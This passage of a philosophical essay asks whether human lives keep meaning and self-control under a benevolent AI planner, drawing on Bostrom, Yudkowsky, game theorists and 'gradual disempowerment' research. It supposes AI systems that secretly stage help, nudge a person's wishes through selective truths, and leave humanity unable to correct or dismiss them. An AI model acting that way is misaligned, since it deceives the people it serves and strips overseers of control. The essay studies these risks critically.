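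C. Thi Nguyen takes a different view in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020). He distinguishes playing in order to win from "striving play", in which people take on the aim of winning for the sake of the struggle. In Twister, for example, the fun is in everyone falling over, but it's only funny if they are all trying to stay up. A striving player wants a close match, while someone who only wanted victories would do better to look for weak opponents. The striving player still tries hard to win, but may have forgotten the score by the next day.

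According to Hurka (2022), Nguyen places much of the value of striving play in aesthetic experience. Players can enjoy the elegance or harmony of their own actions, as a climber might enjoy a neat sequence of moves. Hurka agrees that these experiences are worth having but doubts that they account for as much of the value of games as Nguyen claims. The two views are close, since Hurka also quotes Nguyen as saying that in most games striving is desirable only when the challenge is appropriately difficult. Both views suggest that games can keep their value in a world run by AI, because better machines don't make a climb easier or less elegant.

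John Danaher goes furthest in defending a life of games in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He thinks people should welcome the end of paid work, because most jobs are bad for the people who do them. He compares two futures. In one, people upgrade their bodies and brains to keep up with the machines. In the other, which he prefers, they leave the important problems to machines and spend their lives on games and other low-stakes activities. Danaher calls this a virtual utopia, though it doesn't require virtual reality technology. Chess with wooden pieces is virtual in his sense because little depends on the result, but the players' skill, their friendships and any cheating are still real.

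Defenders of play can also point out that most jobs today are not much like curing cancer. Someone who spends thirty years persuading shoppers to switch between nearly identical toothpastes has a job with practical results, but she probably wouldn't lose much by giving it up for chess. Games can even make people needed. A football team needs a goalkeeper, and a robot can't fill in if the rules allow only human players.

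### Putting the game away

Yudkowsky thinks all this would still leave people with too little. In *Emotional Involvement*, a Fun Theory essay of January 2009, he writes that some video games have brought him to tears, but none has moved him as much as significantly helping one real person. He explains this with the same complaint he made about the Culture's games, that nothing that happens in a game has lasting consequences once you put it away. Even if every game were difficult, new and absorbing, a life spent on them would be a series of disconnected episodes, and he thinks its passions would be weak.

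A planner could fix the weak passions by changing people to care enormously about games. Yudkowsky rejects this because he thinks anyone who attaches happy feelings to whatever is easy to provide has given up on a good life and is just maximizing happiness. He would first look for major events that future people's lives could include, then attach feelings to them in proportion to their long-term effects. His main suggestion is creating a child. He admits that he usually stops speculating there, so he gives few other examples of what would be worth caring about.

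The objection is strong against a game that someone plays alone and then forgets, but weaker against many other games. People meet their closest friends through football clubs, and a chess player may spend forty years developing a style and a rivalry. Readers of the essay pointed out that an online game world carries on when a player logs off, and one reader still reeled at his irrational decisions in matches he had recorded years before. Yudkowsky is also partly wrong about the feelings, since plenty of adults have felt more when their team lost a final than when they gave money to a charity that saves lives.

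Such feelings show that an activity can have lasting effects on a life without having an important purpose. The footballers' friendship lasts even though nobody needed the goals they scored. The feelings can't settle whether consequences are good in themselves, but anyone who thinks they are has to say what is missing from a life that has continuity, friends and strong feelings but only optional aims.

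Games may not satisfy people's need to be needed. Bostrom describes this need in Clearer Thinking's podcast interview *The path to utopia* (2024). He says many people take pride in being a breadwinner or contributing to society, and others at least think their families are better off for having them around. If AI did all of this better, people might feel they had no purpose.

The wish to be needed is a little odd, though, because people who need help have something wrong with them or their situation. A doctor who hoped for an epidemic so she could be useful would be a bad doctor. A better doctor hopes that nobody gets ill, but wants to be there if somebody does. She has no complaint if a planner abolishes illness, even if she is sad to lose her work. The utopians who banned the machines were more like the first doctor.

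People also want to be wanted, which doesn't require anyone to be in trouble. A grandmother may be glad that her grandchildren's parents can manage without her, as long as the children still ask when she is coming. When people say they need to be needed, much of what they mean may be that they want to be wanted.

### Does it have to be real?

Some people object that a life of games wouldn't be real. The usual test of whether reality matters is Nozick's experience machine. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), its user floats in a tank with electrodes in her brain and comes out briefly every two years to choose her next experiences from a large library. Nozick gave three reasons not to plug in. People want to do things, not just experience them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and someone floating in a tank isn't brave or kind or anything else. Finally, the machine would cut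 them off from any reality deeper than what people have made.

Most readers say they wouldn't plug in, but they may just dislike giving up the life they have. Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by asking small groups of students to imagine learning that their lives so far had come from the machine, and to say whether they would stay or go back to reality. Of those told that they were really in a high-security prison, 87 per cent chose to stay. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent did, as did half of those told that they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

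If reality mattered more than anything else, the prisoners would have left. Nearly all the millionaires should have left too if only pleasure mattered, since their real lives sounded delightful. De Brigard concluded that people tend to prefer whatever life they are used to. This preference may not be a bias, because someone who leaves the machine loses everyone she thought she knew. But it makes the refusal to plug in weaker evidence for the value of reality than philosophers had assumed.

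The experience machine is also a poor objection to games. Hurka's complaint is that people on the machine never achieve any goal, but people playing games do. A golfer really gets the ball into the hole, and someone playing chess on a screen really finds the winning move. Their lives might still be lacking because their goals are unimportant, but that is a different complaint.

To test importance, suppose a woman rolls bandages for a hospital every day. She is skilled at it and likes her colleagues, but the hospital no longer needs bandages, and the planner throws hers away at night. She is wrong only about whether her work is useful. If she found out, she would probably be angry about the deception, and then she would stop. Golfers know that nobody needs the ball to be in the hole, and they keep playing. So people find some activities worth doing only because of the result, and games can't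 replace those just by being as absorbing.

### When leisure loses its point too

Bostrom thinks a planner would threaten much more than jobs such as rolling bandages. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) describes a post-instrumental condition, in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. Hammerton (2024), a philosopher who reviewed the book, explains Bostrom's distinction between shallow and deep redundancy. Under shallow redundancy, machines do all the jobs. Bostrom considers this a relatively superficial problem, which people could solve by developing a culture of leisure, with more time for hobbies, the arts, sport, nature and conversation.

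Under deep redundancy, many leisure activities also lose their point. Nobody needs to exercise or study, because tiny robots condition people's muscles while they sleep and an AI can edit knowledge and skills directly into the brain. Even decorating is pointless for someone who only wants a nicer home, since the AI has better taste and can finish the job within hours. The Independent notes that this stage could be years or millennia away.

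Deep redundancy removes only the practical reasons for these activities. Someone who loves running would still have a reason to run, even if she no longer needed to do it to keep her heart healthy. But most people have both kinds of reason, and without the practical one they might not get out of bed to run on a wet morning. Someone learning Spanish to talk to her husband's parents might enjoy the lessons and still never take them if she could be fluent tomorrow without them. It is hard to know how many pastimes would survive, because even people who say they love running may not know whether they would do it without a practical reason.

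In the interview with Clearer Thinking, Bostrom replies by adding one good at a time. He starts with pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too easily and which "might ultimately be the most important single thing". Next he adds what he calls experience texture, so that people take pleasure in something, such as beauty or an important truth, rather than just lying in a dark room feeling wonderful. Then he adds activity that is worthwhile in itself, and artificial purpose to make it possible. An artificial purpose is a goal that people set themselves in order to have something to pursue. Because an AI could achieve most goals immediately, people would have to include limits on the method in the goal, as golfers do when they aim to get the ball into the hole using only clubs. Bostrom therefore recommends games in Suits's sense, alongside pleasure and beauty.

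In *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, the blogger Scott Alexander doubts that sport would survive. If scientists perfectly understood the biology and training behind weightlifting, a computer could predict exactly how much each lifter could lift in two years' time, and competitions would mostly test who had stuck to the programme. If people had robot bodies, the person with the best body would win. Alexander is right that this would ruin some contests, and top competitors would suffer most. But thousands of people run marathons knowing that they can't win and roughly what time they will finish in, and they still have to run the distance themselves. Games of skill between well-matched players would also be harder to forecast than weightlifting.

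Other critics think Bostrom leaves the hardest questions unanswered. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must be directed at what is good in a way that produces something of value, which people whose efforts are redundant can't do. According to Hammerton, Bostrom replies that they could still love and appreciate the good, perhaps better than we can, and offers a theory of meaning on which this could be enough. Hammerton thinks the theory merits consideration, but objects that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals or say how to weigh different goods against each other. Without a way to weigh them, we can't tell whether the pleasure and beauty of such a life would make up for a loss of meaning.

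The complaint seems fair, and others besides Hammerton have made similar complaints. *Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, a blog post by the economist Robin Hanson, quotes a reader who complained that after a long build-up Bostrom runs out of time and leaves the main question unanswered. Agatonović (2025) points out that people have traditionally realized themselves through work, and that it would be unrealistic to assume a technologically mature world would still need it. In *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity's 'Big Retirement'*, an interview from May 2026, Bostrom instead emphasized that meaning is only one of several values in the book, and that the end of drudgery could be a wonderful emancipation. That is a reasonable thing to tell someone with a dull job, but it would be less comforting to someone whose job was the best thing in her life.

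### A friend who wants something from you

Games give people purposes they have made up for themselves. Bostrom's most interesting answer is that a person's purpose could also come from somebody else. He illustrates this in the interview with two people, A and B.

Anna cares about Ben and wants him to have what he wants. Ben is getting married, and he wants Anna to write and give a speech. The planner could write a much funnier speech, or even build a robot that looked and sounded like Anna, but neither would give Ben a speech by Anna. So Anna has something to do that nobody can do for her, however capable machines become, and she didn't invent the reason for doing it.

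This isn't a game by Suits's definition. A golfer gives up an easier way of getting the ball into the hole, but Anna has no easier way of giving Ben what he wants. She could cheat by having an AI write the speech and pretending it was hers, and Ben might never know. On a desire theory of well-being, he would still have missed out, because he wanted Anna's own words and didn't get them. A hedonist would say he had lost nothing if he enjoyed the speech just as much.

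Bostrom suggests that people could give each other purposes deliberately. Ben could arrange to be happier if Anna did something, which would give her a real reason to do it. Alexander describes a version in which one person pledges to be sad unless another climbs Everest, and finds it a little gimmicky. It is gimmicky because the climber only removes a sadness that her friend created for her to remove, and he would be just as well off if he called off the pledge. The wedding speech is different because Ben would want Anna to give it even if she had plenty of other things to do. He wants it because she is his friend, and giving her a purpose is just a side effect.

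A planner could take this purpose away without being better at speeches, for example by altering Ben so that he no longer minded who wrote the speech. Ben would then have no unsatisfied desire, but Anna would have nothing to do. A planner aiming to satisfy people with as few resources as possible would have reason to do this often, because a wish for something from a particular person is hard to satisfy.

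Ben might also change without any interference, by coming to prefer the company of machines. The interviewer, Spencer Greenberg, mentions a friend who would still rather talk about her problems with him than with an AI, but who doesn't feel that way about all her friends. Bostrom agrees that people would lose one way of helping each other if AIs became better companions. He isn't sure this would be bad, and wonders whether older people dislike the idea just because of how they grew up. But if Ben didn't much care whether he heard from Anna, he couldn't give her a purpose.

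A task like writing a speech would fill only a little of people's time in utopia. Bostrom thinks traditions could fill more of it. He says a community that had robots perform its rituals wouldn't have kept up its tradition. Something similar is true of honouring one's ancestors, or of singing in a choir that one's town has had for two hundred years. He compares such reasons to stars, which are always there but hidden in the daytime by the brightness of the sun. The sun stands for all the suffering and injustice that people urgently need to address at present. Alexander worries that religion, at least, might not survive perfect knowledge. If everyone knew exactly which acts of worship God required, going to church would be like doing one's taxes. That seems too gloomy about traditions in general, since a family tradition of making the same dumplings every New Year doesn't depend on any mystery.

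A friend's wishes can give a task consequence, but they don't necessarily make it challenging or novel, a limit that Bostrom's examples tend to obscure. Ben may be delighted with a short and clumsy speech, and the family may make the dumplings the way it always has. People who wanted all three goods would need friends who wanted difficult things from them, as a cellist has when her quartet can't play late Beethoven unless she practises.

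### Three senses of consequence

People who say games don't matter can mean several things. A task can matter because somebody's survival depends on it, because another person cares about it, or because it changes history. An AI planner would affect each of these quite differently.

| What makes the task matter | Example | Under an AI planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survival depends on it | Bringing in the harvest | Gone, if the planner steps in when people fail |
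| Another person cares about it | Anna's speech | Remains while people care who does things |
| It changes history | Ending slavery | Mostly gone, unless people keep the important decisions |

A planner would leave almost no tasks on which survival depends, even if people still did the work. If it stood ready to send food whenever a harvest failed, a farmer's family wouldn't depend on the farmer, even if he never needed the help. The planner could restore the stakes by promising not to step in, but then some families would starve. The loss is real but hard to regret, because few people who have faced that kind of danger would want it back, and Suits's utopians had to fool themselves before they wanted it.

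Tasks that matter because another person cares about them would survive, however capable the planner is, because people often want something done by a particular person. Games can be among these tasks. The goalkeeper's team-mates care whether she turns up, and a parent who teaches a child chess does more for the child than pass on the rules. This sense of consequence also answers much of Yudkowsky's objection, because a friendship or a tradition continues after the game is over. It doesn't answer all of it, because Yudkowsky compared games with significantly helping someone, and a friend who has everything can want Anna's speech without being in any trouble.

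Hardly anyone changes history now, as Alexander says, so most people would personally lose little of this kind of consequence, though they might still mind if changing history became impossible. A schoolgirl who dreams of curing a disease will probably never do it, but the dream gives her a reason to study biology. Under a planner, she could no more hope to cure a disease than to discover America. The people who do change history would lose more, because an AI would make the discoveries and probably design the institutions as well.

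Decisions differ from discoveries because a planner can know the effects of every possible law without being entitled to choose one. Alexander suggests politics as a source of meaning that Bostrom barely discusses. People would still disagree about how to bring up children or whether to let someone risk her life on a mountain, and how they settled these questions could affect everybody for centuries. Their choices would therefore stop mattering in this way only if they handed over the decisions along with the work.

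## How a well-meaning planner can take away control of one's own future

People can make every decision about their own lives and still lose control of how their lives turn out, because a planner can adjust to whatever they decide. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *Free to Optimize*, another of the Fun Theory essays. Suppose an AI's goal is for you to have at least $1,000,000. It studies you and your surroundings, predicts that you will earn $999,750 without its help, gives you $250, and does nothing more. You work hard and end up with exactly $1,000,000.

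Your work affected who paid, but not how much you ended up with. You appear to have earned 99.975 per cent of the money yourself, but if you had been going to idle, the AI would have predicted that too and given you the whole million.

Now take an AI that gives everyone a flat $1,000,000, however much or little they earn.

| | If you work | If you idle | Difference your work makes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
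| No AI | $999,750 | $0 | $999,750 |
| Guarantee of at least $1,000,000 | $999,750 + $250 = $1,000,000 | $0 + $1,000,000 = $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Flat gift of $1,000,000 | $999,750 + $1,000,000 = $1,999,750 | $0 + $1,000,000 = $1,000,000 | $999,750 |

Self-steering is how much a person's future depends on their own choices. The flat gift is 4,000 times as big as the $250, but it leaves you with as much self-steering as you would have had with no AI, because every dollar you earn still makes you a dollar richer. Yudkowsky writes that the more generous AI "constrained your destiny less".

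The guarantee works like a welfare payment that the government cuts by a dollar for every dollar earned, while the flat gift works like a basic income. As with welfare, the higher the guarantee, the less depends on the person's own effort. With a guarantee of $1,000,000, someone who could earn $1,200,000 would still have $200,000 that depended on whether she worked. A planner that guaranteed only food and shelter would leave most people's ambitions up to them, but if it guaranteed each person the best life it could devise, nothing they did would make their lives better.

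### What the AI would have done

Someone could object that the AI has already left when you start work. If you idle after that, you will have $250 instead of a million, so your work makes a big difference. Yudkowsky's answer relies on Newcomb's problem, in which you can take only a closed box, or take it along with a box that visibly holds a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would leave the other box. Yudkowsky would take only the closed box, because he treats the prediction as depending on his decision even though it came earlier. By the same reasoning, if he decided to idle, the AI would have foreseen it and paid him in full.

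Many philosophers would take both boxes, since the money is either there by now or it isn't. But they can still accept the lesson of the example. The puzzle arises only because Yudkowsky's AI pays in advance. If it instead waited until 31 December and then topped everyone up to a million, it wouldn't have to predict anything, and your work would plainly make no difference to the total.

Yudkowsky also accepts the stranger conclusion that you have no self-steering if an AI gives you a million dollars and lets you earn your $999,750 because it wants you to have exactly $1,999,750. Everything happens just as it did under the flat gift, but this AI would have given you the full $1,999,750 even if you had idled. Yudkowsky has an imaginary opponent call this "a bit scary", since how good your life is now seems to depend on the details of how a machine thinks.

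One commenter on the essay put it more simply, saying that what matters is what the AI would have done if you had worked more or less hard. Caring about that isn't very strange. A football match isn't a fair contest if the referee would have cheated had the other team taken the lead, even if that team never led and he made every decision correctly.

The people who played still played well, though, and the same goes for the person who earned $999,750. In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a man who decides for his own reasons to do something that a hidden controller would otherwise have made him do. Frankfurt argued that the man is responsible for it, because the controller never had to step in. So the guarantee needn't take away the challenge of the work or the skill that went into it, although it does take away the consequences, at least financially.

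### Measuring control in bits

The computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a way to measure this kind of control in 2005. They called it empowerment, and defined it as the most information that an agent's actions can carry about what happens later:

empowerment = the largest possible value of H(S) − H(S | A)

A is the action, S is the later state, and H is uncertainty in bits. H(S) is an observer's uncertainty about the later state before learning the action, and H(S | A) is their uncertainty after learning it. "Largest possible" means that we try every way of mixing the available actions and keep the largest value.

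Here the actions are working and idling, and the later state is your bank balance. Under the guarantee, the balance is always $1,000,000, so there is no uncertainty to remove and your empowerment is 0 bits. Under the flat gift, if you are equally likely to work or idle, the balance is equally likely to be $1,999,750 or $1,000,000. That is 1 bit of uncertainty, and learning which you did removes all of it. No other mix of working and idling does better, so your empowerment is 1 bit.

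Luck reduces self-steering. If a farm succeeds nine times in ten when the farmer works hard and one time in ten when she is idle, she has only about 0.53 bits of self-steering. A planner that protected her crops from hail and disease, so that work always succeeded and idleness always failed, would raise that to 1 bit. So helping people can increase their self-steering if it removes accidents that would otherwise have decided things for them.

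But empowerment has serious gaps as a measure of what people care about, because it ignores how much the outcome matters. Choosing among 1,024 shades of curtain gives someone 10 bits, while choosing which of two people to marry gives them 1. The flat gift would still give you 1 bit if your year's work earned a single cent. This is a problem for anyone training an AI to empower people, because the AI could score well by offering endless trivial choices.

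The measure also doesn't account for whether people know what their actions will do. Eight unmarked buttons with eight different results provide 3 bits, but nobody can use them to choose a result without knowing which button does what. Yudkowsky's idea of living by one's own strength includes understanding some of how one's actions lead to their results. He took this partly from law, where judges follow earlier decisions so that people can make contracts and plans knowing how the courts will treat them.

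How much control you have also depends on what we count as the later state. If it includes what you know, then a year of plumbing and a year on the sofa lead to different states, so you keep some control even with the guarantee.

### Help that makes people stop trying

The flat gift preserves the link between what people do and what they get, but it can still do harm. Yudkowsky mentions children with hundred-million-dollar trust funds from their parents, who have plenty they could do but too little reason to do it. He adds that this depends on genes as well as money, and that some children are not spoiled. He cites no studies, and the Swedish lottery winners are a mild reason to doubt that the danger is great. Their prizes were flat gifts and most kept working, although hardly anybody wins a hundred million dollars.

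People can also stop trying because they trust someone to rescue them. A climber who believes that a helicopter is always ready may prepare carelessly, and she may die if she is wrong. Her survival still depends on her preparation as much as it ever did. Under a secret guarantee, by contrast, people keep trying even though their efforts no longer affect the outcome. A planner could therefore solve either problem without reducing the other.

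### Surprises that somebody planned

*31 Laws of Fun* raises another danger, that a planner might arrange people's lives so thoroughly that they no longer need to imagine and plan their own futures. Yudkowsky also says in the essay that people shouldn't know exactly how their lives will improve, and that the improvements should come as pleasant surprises. A planner could easily supply these. It might seat a woman next to her future husband on a train, or have a lost letter turn up on a bad day. Her own efforts would still bring results, and she wouldn't rely on the help because she wouldn't know about it.

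This wouldn't necessarily be bad for her. People enjoy detective novels and surprise parties, and somebody planned those. Whether it was bad depends on what the planner would have done if she had missed the train. If it had already chosen the husband and would have kept arranging meetings until one worked, the outcome was guaranteed and her choices had little to do with whom she married. If it just put interesting strangers on trains and left the rest to her, it acted much like a thoughtful host deciding where guests sit.

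Even if a planner staged discoveries harmlessly, the person making them would be mistaken about what she was learning. A child hunting for Easter eggs learns where her parents like to hide things, which is fine for a game. But a geologist who found out that a planner had buried all her fossils to keep her interested would feel that she had learned nothing about the past.

### Would it help to hide the help?

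Since people relax when they expect to be rescued, a planner might announce that it will never help and then help anyway. Yudkowsky remarks that this didn't work too well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, successive heads of the US central bank. Bankers can remember the last rescue, and they take bigger risks if they expect another.

A superintelligent planner might be better at deceiving people, but it would have a lot to hide. After a few decades, people would notice that nobody they knew had ever been ruined. The planner would have to fake some disasters or stop people from comparing their experiences. To keep them trying, it would have to control more of what happens in their lives.

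Secrecy also does not restore the link between what people do and what they get. A worker under a secret guarantee is in the same position as the woman who rolled bandages that the planner threw away every night. Yudkowsky says people are allowed to want things to be true as well as to feel a certain way. He wants to actually steer his own life, just as someone might want a love affair with a real person rather than a convincing puppet. Hedonists will disagree, as they do about Nozick's experience machine, and the money example does not settle the matter.

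The planner could instead change people so that they kept trying even when they knew help was certain. Yudkowsky would rather change people's surroundings before changing people. The change would also serve people badly if help were guaranteed, because they would work hard at things that would turn out the same if they did nothing.

### Help that changes what people want

So far the planner has only adjusted the results of people's choices, but it could also influence the choices themselves. Mitelut and colleagues argue in *Position* (2024) that an AI isn't safe just because it tells the truth and does what people intend, since it can manipulate their intentions. They think AI systems may need to preserve people's long-term agency as a separate, explicit aim.

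Suppose a student who wants to be a musician asks an AI for career advice, and the AI expects her to be more content as an accountant. Over two years it mentions, truthfully, how many musicians are poor and how much some accountants enjoy their work. By the end she wants to be an accountant, and the AI helps her become one. It has always been honest and done what she asked. The empowerment measure would not register this influence, because she could have chosen either career and would have got the one she chose.

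Teachers change what their students want, so changing what somebody wants can't be wrong in general. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues examine how people lose power in real conversations with AI, and say that deferring to an AI is not a problem in itself. A patient who follows her doctor's advice hasn't lost control of her life. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) lists the three central problems in Sharma and colleagues' account as distortions of people's picture of reality, of their value judgements and of their actions. Emotional attachment, reliance and treating the AI as an authority can make these worse.

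By that standard, the student has lost something if she now has a false picture of a musician's life or has let the AI decide what she cares about, but not if she has simply learned that she dislikes being poor. Cases between these are harder to judge, because an adviser who never lies still chooses which truths to mention, and a planner that knew her well could predict how each one would affect her.

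### Living beside superior minds

Yudkowsky thinks vastly superior minds would harm people even if they never meddled. *Amputation of Destiny* compares the Culture with Narnia, the country in C. S. Lewis's children's books. Four children fight the White Witch there, but Aslan, a talking lion, is the one who defeats her. He had gathered the army before the children arrived, and Yudkowsky sees no obvious reason why he needed them.

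Yudkowsky objects to people sharing a playing field with Minds while they are still human, even if laws forbade the Minds to meddle. He imagines an opponent who says that only the meddling is wrong, and asks him whether he would prefer the same technology, health, wealth and freedom without any Minds around. The opponent protests that nobody could have those things without the Minds. Yudkowsky replies that the Minds are then a drawback people accept to get the rest. He has no objection to superior beings existing somewhere, and he would like people to grow into Minds themselves over time.

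This appeals to what readers would prefer and doesn't explain how a Mind that does nothing can hurt anyone. People might suffer from comparing themselves with Minds, but an amateur violinist was no worse off for living at the same time as Jascha Heifetz. *31 Laws of Fun* points out that people already have to compare themselves with six billion others, so Minds would worsen an existing problem.

I think most people would find on reflection that it matters more that Heifetz couldn't play at every wedding, so towns needed their own violinists. A Mind could play at all the weddings at once, build the bridges and teach the children. If this difference is what matters more, people would suffer because the Minds were always available, and Minds that nobody could call on would do much less harm.

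Philip Pettit's work on freedom better supports Yudkowsky's conclusion. Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. People living beside Minds would likewise run their own affairs only for as long as the Minds let them. They would lose standing, though someone might reasonably accept that in return for a very long and healthy life.

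One commenter on the essay appealed to trade, since a country that is worse at making everything can still gain by specialising and exchanging goods. Another replied that this fails if people and Minds compete for the same resources. If a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets, and a human can make one of either, then a human and a Mind together can make 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets, while two Minds can make 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. Anyone who wanted more goods would spend the resources on a second Mind rather than on a human. Another commenter doubted that people could grow into Minds at a comfortable pace, because at least one person out of billions would want to do it at once, and everyone else would then be living beside a superior mind after all.

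### Banks's defence of the Culture

Banks gave the Culture's citizens more say than Yudkowsky's description suggests. Anyone can call a vote on any issue at any time, and everyone, including the machines, has one vote. On local questions, only those affected by the result vote. When the Culture went to war, its ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. The minority declared itself neutral, and many of its members never fully rejoined. Citizens can also leave for another civilisation, but they lose the Culture's technology when they do, and Contact makes sure they don't arrive with too great an advantage over the locals.

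Banks didn't think a life needs an outside purpose. "We make our own meanings, whether we like it or not," he wrote. Every citizen is taught that their easy life is not the natural state of things, and that people worked for it and have to maintain it.

The vote on the war is the strongest part of this defence, because people decided something momentous and those who disagreed got a different future. But everyday votes seem much less impressive. Machines usually carry out the decisions, with people taking turns as something like liaison officers. Even the most arrogant starships "at least pretend to listen" when their guests suggest a detour. In a population of thirty trillion, one person's vote on a general question counts for almost nothing.

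The right to leave is valuable to people who want a harder life, because they could move somewhere that needs them. But it works only if there is somewhere else to go. If one planner ran the whole world, they would have to ask it to set aside a place it didn't run. In Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, AIs called Minds run a society that has manners but no laws, so little stops them from taking more control except their good character and the opinion of other Minds.

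A reader of *Amputation of Destiny* defended the Minds on different grounds, arguing that some people will always try to seize power and that human societies need something like the Minds to protect them. This is a fair challenge to both Pettit's argument and Yudkowsky's, because removing the Minds wouldn't necessarily give everyone control, and whoever took over might be much less kind.

### Physics, insurance and parents

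A planner can take away people's control of their future even if physics already fixes that future. Yudkowsky argues that he is himself a part of physics. If his decisions determine his future, they do so through physical causes, and his future couldn't depend on him in any other way. In a deterministic world without an AI, somebody who had idled would have been poor, but under the guarantee she would not have been. The table of outcomes is the same whether or not determinism is true, so determinism can't be a reason to ignore it.

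Insurance is a better objection because it looks like a small version of the guarantee. A family whose house burns down gets the money for another. But most fires are bad luck, so insurance mainly keeps bad luck from determining how the family will live, much as protecting a farmer's crops from hail does. Insurers also usually make customers pay part of any loss, which gives them a reason to be careful. Good insurance leaves people with more control over their own futures. It would begin to resemble Yudkowsky's guarantee if it also paid people who had never tried to build a house.

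Parents resemble such a planner even more closely, since they often help because of what a child has done or failed to do. Yudkowsky thinks the main difference is precision. Parents may be cleverer than their children, but they can't predict the future or manipulate their children in any fine-grained way, so the children still have plenty to decide. Parents also normally intend to stop helping, as a father lets go of a bicycle once the child can balance. Much of the criticism wouldn't apply to a planner that intended to withdraw as people became more capable, but a planner that is better than people at everything may never see a reason to withdraw.

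### Most people never steered history

People who mourn losing influence over the direction of civilisation may never have had any. A medieval peasant had none. According to *31 Laws of Fun*, our ancestors had some real control over the politics of their small bands, whereas almost nobody now could argue the US Congress out of a bad decision.

Even a peasant whom no historian recorded had some control over his own future, because he decided when to sow and perhaps whom to marry. A planner who guaranteed how his life would turn out could take away that control.

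Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that ordinary people have had a good deal of influence together, mostly without exercising it on purpose. Voting and boycotts are deliberate, but economies and states also have to treat people tolerably well because they can't run without them. In the United States, workers have received around 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending. Firms make what people want because people have money, and people have money mainly because firms need their work. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs guards, who might refuse an order.

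If AI does people's work better than they do, they lose the influence that came from being needed, though elections may carry on as before. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which can listen less to their citizens because they need less tax from them. This can happen without anyone planning it. Companies that keep people in charge lose to those that don't, and governments that insist on human officials fall behind their rivals, even though every AI system does what its owner asked.

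Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome in which people remain rich but have a shrinking share in economic decisions. They draw a parallel with Indigenous peoples in North America, many of whose artists now produce more elaborate work and reach more people than before, while their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them. In the more extreme outcome, people can't afford land or energy because AI systems outbid them.

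The flat million dollars leaves each person free to decide what to make of her own year, but it also makes her dependent on whoever pays it, and she could lose that freedom if the payments stopped. If a government shares out the profits of AI, its citizens rely more than ever on a state that no longer needs them. Kulveit and colleagues say that such redistribution merely shifts the burden, since people then depend on the state continuing to serve them when it could do without them.

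A planner that meant well would never stop them, and would never let machines outbid people for land. But people would have no way to correct it if it was mistaken about what was good for them, or if it changed. So even a hedonist, who doesn't think control is valuable for its own sake, has a strong reason to keep some. Kulveit and colleagues also say that losing the power to direct resources would be an enormous loss of human potential even if nobody's quality of life fell below today's level. They don't argue for this at length, and a hedonist would ask who was worse off.

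The forecast is open to doubt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises scenarios like this one for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI. That progress might well be interrupted, for better or worse, if a society that was losing its jobs and its control of government became unstable. Voters might also notice and act while they still could, though Kulveit and colleagues think the pressures in business, politics and culture would reinforce one another and make that difficult.

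AI can disempower people in ways that have little to do with cruelty. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports three ways that Bales described in 2024. AI systems could dominate people by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate them so that they can't get what they want, or disenfranchise them by playing the key role in deciding humanity's future. A kind planner might disenfranchise everyone without dominating or incapacitating anyone.

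How bad this would be depends a lot on whether people could reverse the decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic means of getting it back. Someone who lets a planner run her affairs for a year and can then dismiss it has not lost control. But the means of getting control back include knowing how to do the work the planner has taken over. After two or three generations in which nobody had run a power station or judged a court case, people might still have the legal right to dismiss the planner but be afraid to use it.

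## What happened to chess, Go, programming and mathematics once machines pulled ahead

No AI has taken over a whole society's work yet, but machines have overtaken people at chess and then Go, and by 2026 programming and mathematics seemed to be going the same way. These fields test only part of the worry about a world run by AI. The people in them know that a machine can do their favourite activity better, but they still live in a world that needs people for most other things.

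### Chess

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, in 1997. Within ten years a program running on ordinary hardware had beaten Vladimir Kramnik, who held the title by then. People kept playing chess. Chess.com, the largest chess website, announced in December 2022 that it had 100 million members. That figure includes abandoned accounts, but the next month the company counted more than ten million people active in one day.

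Having a phone that could easily beat them evidently didn't put people off chess, but chess programs probably didn't cause most of this growth. Lockdowns kept people at home in 2020, and by Netflix's count 62 million households watched *The Queen's Gambit*, a drama about a chess prodigy, in its first four weeks.

Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* says that matches between people and machines no longer have any point, because the machines win every time. Matches between people still do. Preparing for an old rival is as hard for a club player as it was in 1990, or slightly harder, since the rival now trains with an engine too. Engines have also helped spectators, because broadcasts now show a running estimate of who is winning, and a beginner can see that the champion has blundered before the champion notices.

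Keeping chess a contest between humans takes a lot of policing. Officials search players with metal detectors, ban phones and often delay the broadcast of moves, so that an accomplice can't send back advice in time. Websites compare players' moves with an engine's choices and close suspicious accounts. In 2019 a grandmaster took a phone into a toilet cubicle during a tournament in Strasbourg, and FIDE, the international chess federation, banned him for six years and took away his title.

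An easy way to get the result of a challenge without meeting it can spoil a game even for people who never use it, because they can't be sure about everyone else. In 2022 Magnus Carlsen, then world chess champion, withdrew from a tournament after losing to a nineteen-year-old, and later said he believed the teenager had cheated more than he had admitted. The teenager had admitted cheating online when he was younger, but he denied ever cheating in face-to-face games, and nobody has shown that he did.

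In top-level chess, engines have harmed novelty more than challenge. Professionals memorise long opening sequences checked by computer, and some of their games reach a new position only after about twenty moves. In 1996 the former world champion Bobby Fischer proposed a remedy, shuffling the pieces behind the pawns into one of 960 starting positions. Magnus Carlsen and other leading players have taken it up. Most amateurs don't need it, because they forget opening theory by about the sixth move.

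### Go

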